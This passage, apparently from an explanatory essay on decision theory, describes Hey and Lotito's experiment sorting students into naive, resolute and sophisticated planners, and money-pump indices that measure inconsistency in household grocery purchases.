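| Naive | Go on, then take the £30 | 25% chance of £30 | The value of a 20% chance of £50 |
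| Resolute | Go on, then gamble | 20% chance of £50 | The value of a 20% chance of £50 |
| Sophisticated | Stop at once | 25% chance of £31, otherwise £1 | The value of stopping at once |

The naive student loses in the same way as someone in a money pump. They have the same chance of winning as if they had stopped at once, but end up with £1 less whether they win or lose.

The second choice separates naive students from resolute ones. The last column helps identify the sophisticated students, since someone who stops at once might just like that prospect best. Hey and Lotito therefore included a tree that offers the same three prospects in a single choice. A sophisticated student should pay more for that version because they can't change their mind later, while a naive or resolute student should value both versions equally.

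To learn these values, Hey and Lotito had the students bid for the trees in groups of five. The highest bidder for a randomly selected tree paid the second-highest bid and received whatever they had won in that tree. Hey and Lotito didn't ask the students for their plans, because asking might have prompted them to start planning, and making them carry out a stated plan would have turned the task into a single choice.

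People also answered the same question differently 25–35% of the time in earlier experiments. Hey and Lotito therefore combined each student's 12 bids with their decisions in 12 trees and calculated which type was most likely to have produced them.

| Students | Naive | Resolute | Sophisticated |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 | 25 | 20 | 5 |
| The 28 who clearly departed from expected utility | 15 | 12 | 1 |

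The second row is more informative, because all three types behave alike if they follow expected utility theory. Even there, the labels are best guesses. In one version of the calculation, a student had a 63% chance of being naive, 31% of being sophisticated and 6% of being resolute.

Hey and Lotito had expected resoluteness to be difficult, so the number of resolute students surprised them. They suggest that the students used the bidding time to work out a strategy. Each student had 15 minutes for every set of four trees and could practice as often as they liked. The subjects who picked squares on a screen had no such chance to practice, which may be why they showed no sign of following an earlier plan.

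Georgalos (2016) found a very different mix in an experiment where people invested money without knowing the chances. Most of those who cared about ambiguity were sophisticated, and only a few were naive or resolute. The shares therefore seem to depend heavily on the task, and we can't tell from either experiment how many people in general choose by policy.

The upfront pump works only on people who look ahead, so it would have worked on few of Hey and Lotito's students, even if they had shared the scholar's preferences.

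### Finding money pumps in shopping receipts

Economists can also estimate how exploitable people are from their purchases, without trading against them. They assume that if a household buys one basket of goods when it could have afforded another, it likes the first at least as much. Under this assumption, a household's purchases sometimes imply contradictory preferences.

Suppose a household buys coffee and tea in two different weeks:

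| | Price of coffee | Price of tea | Basket bought | Cost | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | $1 | $2 | 1 coffee, 2 teas | $5 | $4 |
| Week 2 | $2 | $1 | 2 coffees, 1 tea | $5 | $4 |

Each week, the household buys a basket for $5 when it could buy the other week's basket for $4. A trader with a stock of both goods could sell the household its chosen basket each week, then buy the other basket to restock. After two weeks, the trader would have the original stock and $2 more. The household would have paid $10 for goods it could have bought for $8 by buying each basket in the other week.

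Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, turn this profit into an index. If *pₖ* is the list of prices at purchase *k*, *xₖ* is the basket bought, and *pₖ* · *xₖ* is its cost, the money pump index for a cycle of *n* purchases is

MPI = Σ *pₖ* · (*xₖ* − *xₖ₊₁*) / Σ *pₖ* · *xₖ*

where the first purchase follows the last. The top of the fraction is the trader's profit, and the bottom is what the household spent. In the example, the index is $2/$10, or 20%.

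Echenique and colleagues applied the index to two years of food purchases by 494 American households, grouped into four-week periods. They found contradictions for 396 households, but typically only two or three each, out of 325 possible pairs of periods and many thousands of longer cycles. The index for these contradictions averaged about 6%, or about $12.80 of the average monthly food bill of $213.

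Even this may overstate the problem. The researchers knew the shelf prices but not every coupon available to shoppers, and they found that the resulting errors in the price data could explain all the contradictions. But their test tends to miss real violations, so it doesn't show that the households were rational.

Avoiding contradictions isn't evidence of careful shopping. When Echenique and colleagues simulated households that divided their budgets at random, only three or four out of 494 contradicted themselves, far fewer than among the real households.

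### Counting every possible saving

The index is also hard to calculate in full. With 26 periods, there are more than 10²⁵ possible cycles, so Echenique and colleagues checked only those with up to four purchases. *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, a comment on their work by Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues, shows that calculating the average or median index is impractical for large data sets.

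Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2026), in *Revealed preference with optimal transport*, use a different measure, the total money pump. They keep all the household's baskets but rearrange them among the dates to minimize the total bill. The total money pump is the actual bill minus that minimum. Finding the cheapest arrangement is an optimal transport problem, like matching bakeries to cafés at the lowest delivery cost.

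In the coffee and tea example, the total money pump is also $2, but it can include losses that the money pump index leaves out. Suppose someone buys two bags of coffee when the price is $2 and one bag when it is $1. They spend $5, but would have spent $4 if they had bought two bags in the cheap week and one in the other. The total money pump is therefore $1. These purchases don't count as a contradiction under the money pump index, because the dollar spent in the cheap week couldn't have bought two bags.

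Lanier and colleagues prove that the total money pump equals the smallest amount the shopper could have overspent, if the same measure of value applies to their baskets in every period and they care about the total value. This makes the total money pump easier to interpret, but the condition doesn't hold for a shopper whose needs change from week to week. This shopper may have had guests in the expensive week, in which case they may not have wasted anything.

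Lanier and colleagues also consider shoppers who rely on outdated prices. If the person who bought two bags at $2 thought coffee still cost $1, they may have consistent preferences and still overpay. The receipts show how much a trader could have made, but the same receipts could come from changing needs, outdated prices or inconsistent preferences.
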